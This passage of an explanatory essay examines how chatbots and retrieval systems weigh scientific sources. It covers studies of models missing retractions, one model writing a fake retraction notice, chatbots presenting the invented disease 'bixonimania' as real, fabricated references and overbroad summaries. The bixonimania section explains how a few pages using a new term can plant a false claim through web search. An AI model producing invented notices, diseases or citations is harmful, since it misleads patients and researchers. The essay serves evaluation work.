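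The models also overreacted to individual results. Igoe and colleagues measured this by comparing how far each result moved a model's odds with how far it should have moved them, judging by which hypotheses turned out to have support. This comparison applies the likelihood ratio from the odds calculation to a model's own changes of belief. The test involved no journal names, so hiding them would not be enough to stop a model from giving one paper too much weight.

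None of these experiments directly compares the influence of a named journal with that of a field's consensus. The source-swap studies mostly used small or older models and often made them choose between two options, whereas a chatbot can explain that the evidence conflicts. Invented facts also have no consensus behind them. A direct test would need real questions with a well-documented consensus. Researchers could give a model a new paper that contradicts that consensus, vary only the journal's name, and ask for a probability each time.

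The earlier odds calculation gives a standard for judging the answers. Moving a good paper from the weaker journal to the stronger one raised the probability of an unlikely claim only from 14% to 23%. If a model raised its estimate from 14% to 60% because of the name *Nature* alone, it would be multiplying the odds by about 9, far more than the replication records support.

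## What chatbots do with retracted and invented papers

Retracted papers are a useful test of chatbots because the right answer is on record. A chatbot that still presents the finding as sound may lack information about the retraction, have it but leave it out, or have web access but not search. These failures need different remedies, but a single wrong answer rarely shows which one occurred.

### When nobody asks about retraction

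In 2025 Mike Thelwall, a data scientist at the University of Sheffield, and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns. They gave the model, GPT-4o mini, each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the paper's quality. Khedkar reports in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that none of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or the serious concerns. The model rated most of the papers as world-leading or internationally excellent. When it criticised a paper's methods, the criticism was unrelated to the reasons for the retraction or correction.

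Thelwall's team didn't mention retraction in the prompt because ordinary users wouldn't think to ask about it. This makes the test realistic, but when a model's answer omits a retraction, the test can't show whether the model lacked that information or had it and didn't report it.

The team also asked ChatGPT whether specific claims from the retracted papers were true. Almost two-thirds of the time, it said they were likely true, partly true or consistent with other research. It called them false only 1% of the time. Some of the favourable answers may have been correct, since a plagiarised paper can report a true result, but 1% is very low for claims from retracted papers.

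### When someone asks directly

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models without web access whether 161 papers from the earlier set had been retracted. All 161 had been, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The papers had also attracted a lot of attention online, which gave the models the best chance of having learned about the retractions.

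| Model | Retracted papers it recognised | Retracted papers it missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

The models tended to recognise the same papers. All three recognised 14, when chance agreement would have produced fewer than one, and all three missed 125. They had therefore learned something about a few famous cases, but they usually got the details wrong. For example, Gemma correctly identified a superconductivity paper as retracted, but gave fabricated data as a reason, which the official notice did not mention.

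These results may understate the models' knowledge of retractions. The prompt called for an answer about the paper "from its title and abstract", and many models replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction. Some may have searched the text when they could have answered from memory. Asking what the models remembered about the paper might have produced better results.

The second study also suggests that ChatGPT could have recognised some of the retractions it failed to mention in the first. The first study included 173 retracted papers. If GPT-4o mini could recognise 15% of the retractions, about the average for the three later models, it wrote some 780 reports on about 26 papers it could have identified as retracted, without mentioning any of the retractions. Testing this properly would require asking the same model both questions about the same papers.

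Gaps in training data can explain much of what models don't know. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and found about 12,200. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Gracia's company sells tools in this field, and an AI model did most of the checking, but the result is consistent with research on citations to retracted papers. This gap does not fully explain Thelwall's results, because the retractions he chose were prominent enough that models had probably seen news about them elsewhere.

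Models seem able to use a warning when they have one. Thelwall's collection of supposedly sound papers accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" in the title, and the models gave the right answer eight times out of nine when they received the full text. Gracia tested five models on 59 corrections to European Union laws. When the models saw the original and corrected passages without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, barely above chance. When the passages had dates and a label identifying the official correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. The label made the answer nearly obvious, and the test used laws rather than scientific papers, but missing labels still seem to be a bigger problem than models' inability to understand them.

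### What a low false-alarm rate shows

Thelwall's models rarely made the opposite mistake of calling an unretracted paper retracted. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals owned by MDPI, a large open-access publisher. They called a paper retracted in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers, or 0.06%. When he gave them the full text, the rate was 0.11%.

A program that answered "no" every time would never raise a false alarm, so a low rate does not show that a model can recognise retractions. It has to be compared with how often the model correctly says "yes". Across the three models, that was about 15%. For titles and abstracts, the likelihood ratios are therefore

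"yes" answer: 0.15 ÷ 0.0006 = 250

"no" answer: 0.85 ÷ 0.9994 ≈ 0.85

A "yes" is strong evidence of a retraction, but publishers had retracted only about 12 in 10,000 papers from 2021. For a random paper from that year, a "yes" would raise the probability of a retraction from 0.12% to about 23%, so roughly three out of four such answers would be wrong. The true share of wrong answers is probably higher, because models should recognise fewer retractions of obscure papers. A "no" would lower the probability only from 0.12% to 0.10%, which gives a reader almost no reassurance.

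False alarms can also be detailed. A model wrote a complete retraction notice for a sound paper in an MDPI mathematics journal. The notice named the wrong journal and accused the paper's authors of copying text and figures. A reader could easily mistake such a notice for a real one.

Chatbots wrongly flag valid papers as retracted at a much higher rate when the author has a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues asked 21 chatbots which of 132 papers journals had retracted. The list contained 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that were still valid, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared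 with about 4.5% of those by his namesakes.

The chatbots apparently used Boldt's name as a clue, which is reasonable when they have no other information, since publishers have retracted a great many of his papers. But it is a poor substitute for checking each paper. Among Boldt's papers, a flag raised the odds that a paper had been retracted by a factor of less than 2.8 (50 ÷ 18). If half the papers on a list of his work were retracted, a flagged paper would have less than a 74% chance of being retracted.

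### Looking for errors instead

A model might still detect the flaws in a paper without information on whether the paper has been retracted. Thelwall tested this by giving the three models the full text of the MDPI papers and asking whether each paper's methods contained clear errors. He told them not to mention errors they were unsure about.

The models reported clear errors in most of the papers. Gemma did so in at least 97% of its usable answers for every journal. GPT OSS ranged from 58% in *Humanities* to 95% in *Sustainability*, and DeepSeek from 58% to 86%. Thelwall then checked 30 of the articles by hand. Some of the reported errors were not errors, and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. He found only two plausible cases, and both were too complex for him to be sure.

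If most of these papers are sound, Gemma's report of a clear error is almost no evidence that a paper is flawed, because it multiplies the odds by at most 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. GPT OSS did slightly better on *Humanities*, where the maximum is about 1.7. Asking for clear errors may also have encouraged the models to find some.

These models were fairly small, and newer ones can be much better at finding particular faults. In the workplace experiment, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 always spotted an impossible confidence interval when it reviewed the claim alone. But a model that finds real faults in bad papers is useful only if it doesn't also report serious faults in most good papers, so a fair test needs both good and bad papers.

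### Chatbots that can search the web

The products people use often combine a model with a search engine, so they should be able to check whether a paper has been retracted. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five papers retracted shortly before the test. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and they asked whether it had been retracted and why. They made each request twice.

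| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared without a warning in overviews (of 15) | Questions where the repeat answer got a different score (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
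| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

The three tools at the bottom are designed for scientific research, so people might expect them to be the most careful. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the tools' databases don't keep up with retraction notices, but the study could not confirm that this was the cause.

Getting all five answers right is a demanding standard. A tool with an independent 88% chance of answering each question correctly would do so for only about 53% of papers, which was ChatGPT 5's score. The researchers also marked vague warnings as wrong, such as calling a paper "controversial". In 2018, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted one of the 15 papers, which reported a trial of the Mediterranean diet, and replaced it with a corrected version that reached similar conclusions. The best answer about that paper would mention both versions.

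Retracted papers appeared in topic overviews without a warning, which is more worrying. People asking for an overview usually don't have a particular paper in mind, so they have no reason to ask whether it was retracted. ChatGPT recommended Wansink's retracted soy paper in this situation. Even a tool that leaves out a retracted paper may not have checked whether it was retracted, since it could have ranked other papers as more relevant.

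Chatbots can give a different answer when asked the same question again. Consensus's answers got different scores about a quarter of the time, while ChatGPT 4's did for only two of the 75 questions. Even so, ChatGPT 4 got all five answers right for only six papers. Metze and colleagues repeated their test on seven chatbots after three months, with both the original prompt and a shorter one. This time the chatbots described some papers as "worth double-checking" instead of saying yes or no, which Metze called useless in practice. The label could help if the papers given it were much more likely to be retracted than the rest, but someone would still have to check the others.

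The newest model in these tests of retracted papers is the free version of ChatGPT 5 from summer 2025. The leading models of late 2026 may do much better, especially if they check retraction records by default, but no one seems to have published a test of them on the same task.

Checking for retractions would miss findings that later studies refuted but no journal retracted. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control wears it out. A system that retrieved only the early studies would find consistently positive results and could recommend the idea as promising without mentioning a large 2016 replication that found little support for it.

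### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested whether chatbots would treat an invented disease as real. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints about bixonimania, a supposed darkening or pinkness around the eyes caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* notes that the name of the preprints' lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser".

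The team made the preprints easy to recognise as fake. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial of "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding its work in "advanced trickery". A reader could also have recognised the hoax from its scientific errors. The paper gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and sorts patients into skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI.

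Chatbots soon described the disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some users had named the disease in their questions, but others had only asked about discoloured eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says chatbots suggested the disease only after ruling out more common explanations, such as allergies and conjunctivitis.

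Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how text from the web gets into training data. But the April answers came before the second preprint appeared on 6 May, and only weeks after the first blog post. Developers usually take much longer than that to train and release a model, so the chatbots probably found the disease through web searches. If so, the text was in their input and they still did not identify it as a joke.

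The invented disease then appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal owned by Springer Nature. In November 2024 the journal published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, in which Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. They found that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this finding, they described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light and cited one of the fake preprints.

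Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, though she did not measure the effect. It should not have had that effect. The dermatologists had examined patients with dark circles but had not tested whether bixonimania existed. Their sentence about it relied entirely on the preprint, so even after peer review it added no independent evidence.

*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after a reporter from *Nature* asked about it. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the notice pointed to three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease". *Nature* published its report by Chris Stokel-Walker on 7 April. Three days later the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania*, which had been online for almost two years.

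ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about bixonimania even in 2026. It told *Nature* that the disease was probably made up, but a few days later it said the disease was real. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. After *Nature*'s report, several chatbots began to say that bixonimania was invented.

### Why an unknown word is easy to plant

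Bixonimania had an advantage over most false claims because nobody else had ever used the word. If five web pages make a false claim about a topic that 10,000 accurate pages already cover, they are only 0.05% of the total, and a search engine will probably rank many others above them. If the five pages instead introduce a new word, a search for that word can return only those pages.

Training on so few pages might have little effect, because models learn rare facts poorly, but a search engine can find a term that appears on only one page. Web search is therefore the easier way to plant an invented term, even though it is also the best way to find a recent retraction.

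Scientists have not discussed bixonimania, so there is no consensus about it to consult, but their silence is evidence that it is not real. If a real eyelid condition has a 95% chance of appearing in a standard medical reference work and an invented one has no chance, failing to find it there multiplies the odds that it is real by 0.05. If doctors discovered the condition last month, its chance of appearing might be only 10%, and its absence would multiply the odds by 0.9. The preprint described bixonimania as "new and very rare", which made its absence elsewhere seem less suspicious.

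In April 2024, a careful chatbot could still have given a good answer by saying that it had found only blog posts and an unreviewed preprint, and that no medical reference mentioned the disease. The later corrections do not show that chatbots have learned to do this, because news stories now explain that bixonimania is fake. A better test would be to invent several new diseases and vary the number and type of pages that mention each one.

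Chatbots can also invent papers. Chauhan cites a 2026 audit of surgical information in which about a third of the references from the worst models were fabricated or impossible to verify. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between inventing a paper and naming a real one with the wrong details. Readers can often still find a real paper if the volume number is wrong. When a chatbot attributes a nonexistent paper to *The Lancet*, it gives a claim the credibility of a journal whose editors never saw it.

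### Summaries that go beyond the study

Even if a paper is real and sound, a chatbot can overstate its findings. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared scientific papers with summaries written by language models. According to Chauhan, the models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to broaden a study's claims.

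The cannabis trial in *Nature Medicine*, for example, could be summarized as "cannabis relieves chronic pain". That summary leaves out the specific extract, the restriction to low back pain, the 12 weeks of treatment and how small the benefit was. It also covers nerve pain, for which the Cochrane review found no clear evidence of relief.

A broad claim can't be more probable than a narrower claim that it includes. In the earlier calculation, a doctor who started at 30% and trusted the trial's methods would put the chance that the extract works for back pain at 71%. The chance that cannabis products relieve chronic pain in general, including back pain treated with this extract, can be at most 71% and is probably much lower. A chatbot could therefore give the journal the right weight and still make its readers too confident by describing the result too broadly.

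## Weighting sources when a model looks things up

A chatbot that can search for documents doesn't have to rely on what its model learned in training. The software usually goes through five steps between the question and the answer, and developers can give some sources more weight at each step.

| Step | What the system does | How developers can weight sources |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds documents that match the question | Search reviews and guidelines separately, or favour highly cited papers |
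| Filter | Removes unsuitable documents | Drop retracted papers or journals on a blacklist |
| Rank | Sorts the rest and keeps the best few | Add points for study design, journal or citations |
| Read | Passes the chosen text to the model | Put a label about the source beside each passage |
| Answer | Combines what the documents say | Give some sources more votes than others |

Mistakes in the early steps are the hardest to correct, because a document that the search misses or the filter removes cannot affect the answer.

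### Removing retracted papers

Models handle retractions best by looking them up, since those that Thelwall tested from memory missed more than 80% of them, but research tools did not always do this. In June 2025, journalists asked several tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions.

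Consensus then began combining retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web searches and Retraction Watch's database. When the journalists repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only five of the papers. The drop shows how much a better database can help, though five was still almost a quarter of the papers. Elicit said it removed papers that OpenAlex, a research catalogue, marks as retracted, and was still adding other sources. Ai2 said its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers.

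No retraction database is complete. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that an accurate one requires people to enter everything by hand and a comprehensive one would cost more than anyone can afford. Publishers also label problems inconsistently, and copies of a paper can remain on preprint servers and other websites. A filter that checked only for the word "retracted" would have let the *BMJ* stem cell trial through for more than four months, while it carried an expression of concern. The librarian Aaron Tay points out in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that users can also upload a PDF of a retracted paper, which bypasses the search and any filter attached to it.

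Deleting a retracted paper isn't always the best choice either. Someone who asks about that paper needs to hear about the retraction, so a system should keep the notice and stop using the paper as evidence. Chauhan proposes a score that makes this distinction:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations used as support)

An answer with ten supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers with no warning, would score 0.8. Citing a retracted paper to discuss its retraction would not lower the score. Because retractions are rare, almost any system would score close to 1 on ordinary questions, so the test is useful mainly for topics with many retractions.

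Filtering by journal is much cruder. A filter based on the screening program for questionable open-access journals would remove hundreds of legitimate journals and miss more questionable ones than it caught.

### Ranking by type of evidence

One of the simplest ways to rank documents is to multiply two numbers:

score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested reranking by source reliability on 120 health documents. They chose the reliability scores themselves, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.75 for established news and 0.50 for blogs. Over ten questions, the share of the top five results that were relevant, meaning only that they were on the right topic, rose from 48% to 72%. The share that were false documents planted for the test fell only from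 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the questions.

This method gives every peer-reviewed paper the same 0.95, whether it reports a large trial or a single patient. Medical systems often rank papers by study design instead. In *META-RAG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave each article one to seven points for its type and up to one more for being recent. A language model then assessed the article's methods and how closely its patients resembled the one in the question. They tested the system on 5,000 medical exam questions. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 62.1% without any articles. Its accuracy fell to 60.3% when it received a random selection of the articles found, and rose to 64.3% with META-RAG.

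Sun and colleagues also removed articles that conflicted with the rest. Their program calculates how much of the disagreement would disappear without a given article. If that share is large, the program drops the article unless its reliability score is high. This can remove flukes, but it can also remove the first good evidence against a mistaken consensus. An early paper on bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers might have been dropped, because it contradicted almost all other papers and did not report a large trial.

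Instead of choosing the points by hand, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, estimated them from data on sports rehabilitation. They sorted documents into five grades, from guidelines and expert consensus (A) through systematic reviews (B), randomised trials (C) and cohort studies (D) to everything else (E). Their ranking score is

score = a × relevance + bonus for the grade

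The program adjusts *a* and the bonuses so that passages supporting a reference answer rank above other passages. A higher grade's bonus must be at least as large as a lower grade's. The grade matters mainly when two documents are about equally relevant. For example, if *a* is 1 and a review gets 0.5 points more than a cohort study, a review with a relevance of 1.8 outranks a cohort study with 2.0, but not one with 3.0.

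In tests on 327 questions, ranking by relevance alone put the supporting passage ahead 52% of the time. Adding hand-chosen bonuses raised this to 59%, and learned bonuses raised it to 64%. The final answers hardly changed. They covered 83.0% of the expected facts with the learned bonuses and 82.2% without them, and matched 78.8% of the details in the question, such as the patient group and treatment, compared with 76.8%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their grades don't account for the quality of individual studies, so a badly run trial gets the same bonus as a good one.

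These systems rank expert consensus differently. Zhang and colleagues put it in the top grade, together with guidelines. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), which describes a system for psychiatry, puts it in the lowest of five levels, and *Med-R²* (2025) does the same with expert opinion. Either choice can make sense, because "expert consensus" can mean a guideline based on a review of 30 trials, which deserves a high rank, or a panel's opinion on a question nobody has studied, which doesn't. A system that uses only that label can't distinguish them. It would have to check what evidence the experts used. The GRADE ratings in reviews and guidelines serve the same purpose.

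Someone also has to assign each document to a level. *Med-R³* (2025) uses a language model to sort documents into six levels by their structure and characteristics. That is faster than having people read every abstract, as Zhang and colleagues did, but a fabricated paper can have the structure of a randomised trial. *Brain AI Scientist* also considers sample size and other signs of quality. It uses journal metrics only as background, which is sensible because a journal's fame only weakly predicts replication.

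### What research tools do with journals and citations

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, an open-source research tool from FutureHouse, a research organisation. A language model writes a keyword search, and the tool splits the resulting papers into passages and selects those closest to the question. A model then summarises each selected passage and scores its relevance. A model writes an answer from the best summaries, and the system can search again if it has found too little.

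FutureHouse's *PaperQA2 achieves SOTA performance on RAG-QA Arena's science benchmark* explains that the model receives the paper's citation count and an estimate of the journal's quality when it summarises a passage. In an example from the tool's documentation, Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2*, the reference for one paper includes its citation count, 243, and a note that it "is from a domain leading peer-reviewed journal". The tool also checks for retractions, but it has no fixed rule for how much a leading journal should count, so the model has to decide.

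PaperQA2's best-known test doesn't show whether this information helps. Skarlinski and colleagues gave the tool 248 multiple-choice questions about details in recent papers. It correctly answered 85% of the questions it attempted, compared with 74% for people who had or were studying for a biology doctorate. They wrote the questions so that each answer would ideally appear in only one paper. The tool therefore had to find the right paper, but rarely had to choose between contradictory papers from a famous journal and an obscure one.

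OpenScholar, a tool from the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2, uses citation counts more directly. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) describe how the system searches 45 million papers, then adds results from web searches and the ten most cited papers for each set of keywords. It adds a citation score to each passage's relevance score and keeps at most three passages per paper. They found that its small model gave more correct answers than GPT-4o, but they tested the whole system, so the result doesn't show that the citation score helped. *Nature* accepted the paper in 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026).

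The limit of three passages reduces repetition by keeping one long paper from filling the model's input, but it does not help when three papers report the same data. The citation score is harder to defend as a measure of reliability, since Dougherty and Horne found evidence against any relation between citations and replication. OpenScholar also searches a version of peS2o, the collection in which Gracia found thousands of retracted papers.

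Other tools show users how far papers agree. For yes-or-no questions, Consensus displays the share of relevant papers that support each answer. Scite sorts citations of a paper by whether they support it, contrast with it or only mention it, which can reveal a failed replication that a citation count would hide. But both displays depend on what researchers choose to publish and cite, and those choices can be as one-sided as the citations Greenberg examined in his study of beta amyloid.

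### Estimating reliability from agreement

Where no list of reliable sources exists, a system can estimate reliability by checking which sources tend to agree with the others. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built an early version for language models. Their method answers a set of test questions separately from each source, then repeats two steps:

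- Take a weighted vote on each question and treat the winning answer as true. All sources start with equal weight.
- Set each source's reliability, w, to the share of its answers that match the winners, and give it a new weight of Nw − 1.

The method sets N, the number of possible answers, to the number of sources. A source that guesses at random among N answers is right 1/N of the time and gets a weight of zero.

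In one of their examples, the question was when a television series returned. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017 and three gave no answer. An unweighted vote picks 2018. The two sources for 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which give weights of 0.56 and 0.92. The source for 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89, which gives a weight of 4.34. The weighted vote therefore picks 2017, the right answer, by 4.34 to 1.48.

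The method also worked when more than half of nine simulated sources were mostly false, probably because sources that make things up independently tend to give different wrong answers. It did fairly well on real sources too. It estimated that 17.5% of one politician's statements were true, close to the 16.5% that fact-checkers had rated true. But Hwang and colleagues warn that specialised topics have too few other sources to check against. New scientific findings often have the same problem.

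Copying can make the method fail completely. Suppose three of five websites reprint the same news agency, which is wrong on four of ten test questions. The other two sites work independently and are right every time. On the four questions the agency gets wrong, the three copies outvote the accurate sites, and the method accepts the agency's mistakes as true. It then rates the copies 100% reliable and the accurate sites 60%. With N at 5, each copy gets a weight of 4 and each accurate site a weight of 2, so the majority for the wrong answer grows from 3 to 2 to 12 to 4.

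*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the documents found for a single question, and treats a document as more credible if it agrees with the others. Three reports of one press release would therefore raise each other's credibility, even though they share a source. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) relies on user feedback instead. This avoids counting copies as agreement, but most users can't tell whether a medical answer is right.

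A more promising approach is to detect dependence before the vote. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes a method for combining the answers of AI agents. It uses where the answers came from, or how often agents give the same answer, to find groups that depend on each other, and gives those groups less weight. It does not use the current best guess at the truth to find them, because that would be circular when the copies are in the majority. In the example with five websites, treating the three copies as one source would turn the vote into 2 to 1 for the right answer.

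For journals and news sites, origin is a safer clue than agreement to whether one source copied another. Two careful laboratories will often give the same answer because both are right, and a system that looked only at agreement could mistake their results for copies.

### Training a model to use credibility labels

A system can also tell the model how credible each document is and leave the weighting to the model. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled documents as high, medium or low credibility and found that the models of the time made poor use of the labels. They then trained models on about 15,000 examples that included labelled documents and explanations of how the labels supported the right answer.

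One test had 480 news questions, each with a real article and one or more fake ones. An ordinary version of Mistral 7B answered 20% of the questions correctly without labels and 32% with labels, while a version trained to use labels answered 61% correctly. Without that training, labels sometimes lowered accuracy, as with Llama 2 70B, which fell from 43% to 28%.

Pan and colleagues labeled the fake articles low in credibility and the real ones high, so the labels were always correct. The test shows that a model can learn to follow accurate labels, but one that follows labels closely will also follow them when they are wrong. If "high" meant only "published in a famous journal", training would strengthen a preference that most models already have.

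Later research suggests that training can do this by accident. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) reports that changing the source labels on 1,584 claims affected the agents' verdicts, but not their confidence or how they searched. Standard reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good results, made a model with 8 billion parameters rely on the labels more, although the labels were not part of the reward. A likely reason is that the labels often pointed to the right answer during training, as the shop labels did in the experiment by Song and colleagues.

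### Six documents, three ways of counting

Suppose someone asks whether a supplement prevents migraines, and the search returns six documents. A new trial in a famous journal found that it does, and three news sites report the trial. A systematic review in a specialist journal pooled eight earlier trials and found no benefit. The last is a study that found a benefit but has since been retracted for unreliable data. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways of weighting these documents.

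| Document | Answer | Plain count | Prestige weight | Merged sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in famous journal | Yes | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Three news reports | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Systematic review | No | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Retracted study | Yes | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Share for "yes" | | 83% | 85% | 50% |

Weighting sources by prestige gives a slightly worse result than simply counting them, because the retracted study also came from a good journal. Merging removes the news reports, which add no evidence beyond the trial itself, and the filter removes the retracted study, leaving one source on each side.

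An even split is still too crude, because a review of eight trials should count for more than one trial. The odds calculation can allow for this. If the new trial was well run, it multiplies the odds that the supplement works by 5.7, as in the earlier examples. Suppose the review's result is ten times as likely if the supplement doesn't work as if it does. Starting from even odds, the two together give 5.7 ÷ 10 = 0.57, or a 36% probability that the supplement works. Treating all five "yes" documents as separate trials would instead give 5.7⁵ ÷ 10, or odds of about 600 to 1 that it works.

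The 36% depends on the number chosen for the review. If the review's result were only three times as likely for a useless supplement as for one that works, the probability would be 66%. The journal's fame matters less. Even the very uncertain factor of 1.7 for *Nature* and *Science* would raise 36% only to 49%.

If the review were recent enough to include the new trial, counting the trial again would be a mistake, and the review alone would give about 9%. If the review had included the retracted study, someone would have to recalculate the review's result. Software can check for both problems by comparing the review's list of studies with the other documents. It can often trace a news report to its source through a link, a title or a trial's registration number. Developers should merge such reports with their sources before the model reads them. Schuster and colleagues found that instructions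 about credibility and repetition reduce repetition bias but don't eliminate it, and their fine-tuning remedy covered only identical copies.

### Wikipedia's rule for medical sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have long faced the same problem and have a written guideline for medical articles. It advises editors to prefer systematic reviews, guidelines from major medical bodies and recent textbooks, and to look for reviews from about the last five years. It discourages relying on single studies, especially to contradict a review, and warns against using news reports as sources for medical claims.

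For the migraine question, an editor following this rule would cite the review and leave out the other five documents. The editor would not need journal scores, and press coverage could not change the result. A journal's reputation still matters a little, because editors should avoid reviews in disreputable journals.

Relying on reviews delays the use of new evidence, since even a new review can miss a large recent trial, as happened with the cannabis trial in *Nature Medicine*. An encyclopedia can wait for the next review, but a chatbot answering a patient should start from the review and then check for large trials published after the review's search ended.

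Editors do not always follow the guideline, and it can't correct errors on its own. Many of Wikipedia's citations to retracted papers remain uncorrected, and some systematic reviews contain fabricated references. A system that adopted Wikipedia's order of preference would still need to check for retractions and examine how the studies in a review were chosen.

### New journals and new findings

Most source weights are unfair to journals without a track record. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown sources a weight of 0.35, less than the 0.50 they gave blogs. A document from an unknown source that matched the question perfectly would rank below any peer-reviewed paper with a similarity above 0.37.

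A low starting weight can also persist. The system could adjust its weights after each question, but only for source types that reached the top five. Over ten questions, the weight for peer-reviewed papers rose from 0.95 to 1.00, while the weight for unknown sources stayed at 0.35 because none of them reached the top five.

A better method is to start a new journal at the average for similar journals and let its own record gradually take over:

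estimated success rate = (successes + k × average) ÷ (findings tested + k)

Here k determines how much evidence it takes to move away from the average. If the average is 50% and k is 10, a journal with no record gets 50%, one with two successes out of two gets 58%, and one with 80 out of 100 gets 77%. This avoids penalizing a journal for being new or rating it as excellent after two lucky results. The average should come from journals that are similar in relevant ways, so a journal that sends mass emails and hides its fees should start from the average for other journals that do the same.

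Citation scores have the same problem with time. A paper published last week has no citations, so a system that ranks by citations will tend to miss a recent failed replication. It would also have ranked the preprint that refuted the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses near the bottom on the day it appeared, although anyone with the right training could already check the proof.

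## Weighting sources during training

Retrieval systems weight sources each time someone asks a question. Developers can also weight them during training, so that the weighting affects what the model can state from memory. This would help whenever a model answers without searching, but it is harder because ordinary training doesn't account for how reliable a document is.

### How much one document counts

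At each position in a document, training raises the model's score for the token that really came next. The size of the push depends on the probability p that the model already gave that token:

push = 1 − p

Training pushes the model toward each token in the text, and the size of the push is one minus the probability the model gave that token. The push is 0.9 if the model gave the token 10%, and 0.01 if it gave 99%. An unfamiliar claim therefore changes the model a lot at first, even though a careful reader would want stronger evidence for a surprising claim. The changes become very small once the model has learned to predict the claim. Each further copy adds another push, while documents that contradict the claim push the other way.

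Developers could change this by giving each document a weight, w, and lowering

L = −Σ w × log p(token)

In the earlier example, 80 passages said that stem cells reduce heart failure and 20 said that this remained unproven, so the model gave the first ending a probability of 80%. Suppose the 20 cautious passages came from systematic reviews. If each had a weight of 4, the probability would fall to 80 ÷ (80 + 4 × 20), or 50%. With a weight of 16, it would fall to 20%.

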